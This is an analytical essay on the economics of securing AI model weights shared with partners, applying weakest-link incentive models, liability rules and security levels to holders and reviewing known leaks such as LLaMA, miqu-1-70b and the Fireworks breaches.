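The people who guard a partner's copy usually don't bear most of the loss if it leaks. *Economics*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, says that people began to recognize in about 2000 that many security failures come more from wrong incentives than from technical errors. Economists had already studied weakest links as a problem of public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they contribute.

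Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways separate contributions can combine. When contributions add up, as is usually assumed, people are tempted to rely on their neighbors. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone. Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal under this rule, because a neighbor's extra effort can't make up for their own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which participants took turns contributing, and the results strongly confirmed this prediction.

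That sounds encouraging for shared weights, but the good result depends on the parties being alike. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what happens when they aren't. Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ that costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system stays secure. The probability of security, P, depends on the smallest effort, so with two parties, party i's expected gain is:

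vᵢ · P(min(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢxᵢ

In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, each party matches the other's effort until more effort would cost it more than it is worth. Identical parties can reach the level that is best for them jointly. If they differ, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Adding parties makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds security expensive or has little to lose.

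An invented example illustrates the gap between the security two companies choose separately and the security that is best for them together. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and cuts the remaining chance of theft by about 63 percent, so that x units leave a chance of e<sup>−x</sup>. Keeping the weights safe is worth 100 to a developer and 10 to its on-premises customer. Each company would add effort until the chance of theft fell to the cost of a unit divided by the value it has at stake, which is 1 percent for the developer and 10 percent for the customer. The thief takes the easier copy, so the resulting chance of theft is 10 percent. The best chance for the two companies together is 2/110, or 1.8 percent, because they have 110 at stake and each extra unit of protection requires effort from both.

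In Varian's model, the developer would cut its own effort to match the customer's, since anything more would be wasted. A real developer has other things to protect and probably wouldn't do this. But it can't raise the customer's effort merely by setting a good example. Varian found that even when one party moves first and the other can see what it did, security is no higher than the less interested party wants.

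A holder that does care about theft may still underinvest in security if it expects the others to be careless. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains this with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. Each airline can screen the bags it checks in but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other. In the paper's example, an explosion costs 1,000, screening costs 185, and an airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10 percent chance that a bag transferred from it destroys the plane.

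If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 in expected losses and is worth the 185. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, less than it costs, because in a tenth of the cases the plane would be lost anyway. So both airlines may screen or neither may, and neither has a reason to change first, although each would be better off if both screened.

The effect grows with the number of parties when one failure can hurt everyone. Kunreuther and Heal's example is a computer network in which a virus can spread from any unprotected machine. With the same numbers, the value of protecting one machine falls from 200 to 131 if four others are unprotected, and to 24 if twenty are. Weights resemble this case because a leak from any holder can destroy the value of every other holder's access. Heal and Kunreuther's later work on threats that can strike only once also fits weights. It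 gives conditions under which investment by some parties leads the rest to invest too.

Burglar alarms are another of Kunreuther and Heal's examples. A visible alarm protects a house partly by sending the burglar next door. A host can similarly gain if its security sends thieves to another host, because the other company gets the blame. The developer can't gain this way, because it loses the same weights whichever host they are stolen from. It should therefore be willing to pay for its partners' security as well as its own.

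### When does a contract correct this?

A contract can make a careless holder pay, but Varian found that the choice of liability rule matters. If the customer had to compensate the developer in full for every theft, regardless of fault, the developer would have no financial reason to guard its own copy, and under the weakest-link rule both copies need guarding. A negligence rule avoids this by making a party pay only if it falls short of a set standard of care. For weights, the standard could be a list of measures attached to the contract.

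The payment doesn't have to cover the developer's whole loss. In the example with values of 100 and 10, suppose the contract requires enough effort to bring the risk down to 1.8 percent. The customer does better by complying than by ignoring the requirement if it expects to pay at least about 14 in damages for a theft, or one-seventh of the developer's loss. That assumes investigators always trace the theft to the customer. If they could trace only one theft in four, the damages would have to be about 57, and if they could trace only one in ten, even full compensation wouldn't be enough. CoreWeave redacted the limits on damages in its published contracts, so outsiders can't make this comparison for a real host.

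Kunreuther and Heal had the same worry about liability. After the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had carried the bomb and where it came from. They discussed remedies including third-party inspections and industry association rules, which could let airlines refuse bags from any carrier that didn't screen. A developer already has a similar power to refuse, because nobody becomes an authorized holder of its weights without its consent. It can withhold a model until the holder has installed the agreed controls and an inspector has checked them.

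It can also give every holder the same security terms and tell each one that the others have accepted them. This helps when holders are like the two airlines, each willing to invest in security if it trusts the other to, but not when security costs a holder more than its share of the loss even if everyone else is careful. That holder needs a penalty, a subsidy or a less valuable model.

A security standard that suits two companies may be too low for everyone else, because the calculation above left out anyone a stolen model might later harm. Counting them would justify more effort from both companies.

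### Leaks through authorized parties

RAND counts one top model, or arguably two, as irreversibly lost. Both leaks behind that count went through people or organizations to which the developer had given the weights.

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its four LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy. The leaker apparently left in a unique identifier that could identify them, but Analytics India Magazine saw no sign in the first days that Meta had acted on it.

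The LLaMA leak shows that holders' promises do little to protect weights when the developer has many recipients and can't supervise them. It is weaker evidence about cloud hosts, because Meta wanted researchers to download the files and use them on their own machines, and it accepted much more risk than Anthropic or OpenAI would with a current model.

The second leak is closer to the arrangements that developers use now. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the site that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's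 removal.

The copy still had value despite its age and compression. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly published model at the time, in most early tests by users. A developer that sends partners only last year's model therefore reduces its loss from a leak, but that loss may not be small. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the leak doesn't show how well a strict contract would have worked.

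The public knows about both leaks because the leakers posted the files online for anyone to download. A competitor or an intelligence agency would probably keep a stolen copy secret, so the public record is likely missing the thefts that worry security planners most.

The best-known case of 2026 involved access to a model, not its weights. In April, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. This case appears to be the April incident in Anthropic's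 August Risk Report.

The case is still relevant to shared weights because a leak at one supplier apparently made it easier to get in through another. A risk model that treats each holder's risk as independent leaves this out. Intruders at a cloud host might similarly find network plans or passwords that would help them attack the developer or a second host.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports a newer case in which criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, in October 2026. Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6. In the second, the intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it to reach those machines the next day. They took internal data, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data. Fireworks didn't say whether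 this included any model weights. Notion, one of its customers, had used it to serve openly published models, which a thief would gain nothing by stealing.

The second Fireworks breach came through a supplier's supplier. A developer that assigned Fireworks a single level of risk would have to include the risk from that cloud provider, about which it might know nothing. Notion heard from Fireworks on November 2 but didn't learn until November 6 that intruders might have reached its customers' data. A delay like that could give a thief time to finish copying model weights and pass them on.

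Greig also describes attacks in which criminals take over companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access. The security firm Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some companies. These criminals may have little reason to steal weights, because they would need expensive machines to run them. That may be part of why there is no publicly known leak of a closed frontier model from a large cloud host.

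A clean record is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If ten organizations each held closed weights for three years, with a 9.5 percent chance of losing them each year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of a clean record across all ten. This calculation assumes that someone would notice every theft, and nobody has published a count of actual holders or how long they have held the weights. The known cases show that authorized parties can leak weights, but not how often this happens or which kind of holder is the most dangerous.

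### What a developer's own level means after sharing

When partners hold a model's weights, the weights are at most as secure as the developer's own copy. If the developer is at RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) and one partner is at SL2, an attacker who can defeat SL2 but not SL3 can get the weights from the partner. Even if every holder is at SL4, each additional holder raises the combined risk of theft, because RAND's levels leave some chance of failure. Five holders that each have an independent yearly risk of 1 percent have a combined yearly risk of 4.9 percent.

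The developer's security level still fully applies to models and methods it hasn't shared. These can also be better protected than any model in commercial use. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and suggested completely isolated networks for training and research. A developer might honestly claim a higher level for a model in its isolated laboratory than for the same model after launch, even on its own servers.

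A single level for the whole company hides these differences. A developer could instead publish a level for each model and each kind of holder. The entries below are invented.

| Holder | Model held | Strongest attacker its defenses should stop | Are the holder's own staff covered? | Last outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models | State-backed group, standard operation (OC4) | Yes | March 2026 |
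| Developer | Current flagship | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Yes | March 2026 |
| Three cloud hosts | Current flagship | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Technicians yes, executives no | January 2026 |
| One on-premises customer | Smaller model from 2025 | Professional hacker (OC2) | No | None |

This table shows that the flagship has SL3 protection against outsiders wherever it is held, but not against a host's executives. The column on staff would have settled much of the dispute over Anthropic's use of "insider". The smaller model has SL2 protection at best, and nobody outside the customer has tested that protection. A statement that the developer "meets SL4" would be true only of its unreleased models.

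Publishing holders' security levels could help thieves choose a target. The developer can reduce this risk by grouping holders and leaving out names and locations, or by publishing only the lowest level and the number of holders for each model. An outside auditor could receive the full list. A developer that keeps the registry of copies described in the EU Code would already have part of the information, though some partners' contracts may forbid it to share the rest.

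Separate figures for each holder would also help the developer decide whether to accept a new one. In the example with a combined risk of 16.1 percent, the on-premises customer accounts for 9.3 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, supplying that customer adds about $930 million a year in expected losses, far more than most customers would pay. Reducing the customer's risk to 2 percent would save about $745 million a year, so the developer could pay for the customer's guards, hardware and inspections and still save money. Eliminating the developer's own remaining risk would save only about $85 million a year.
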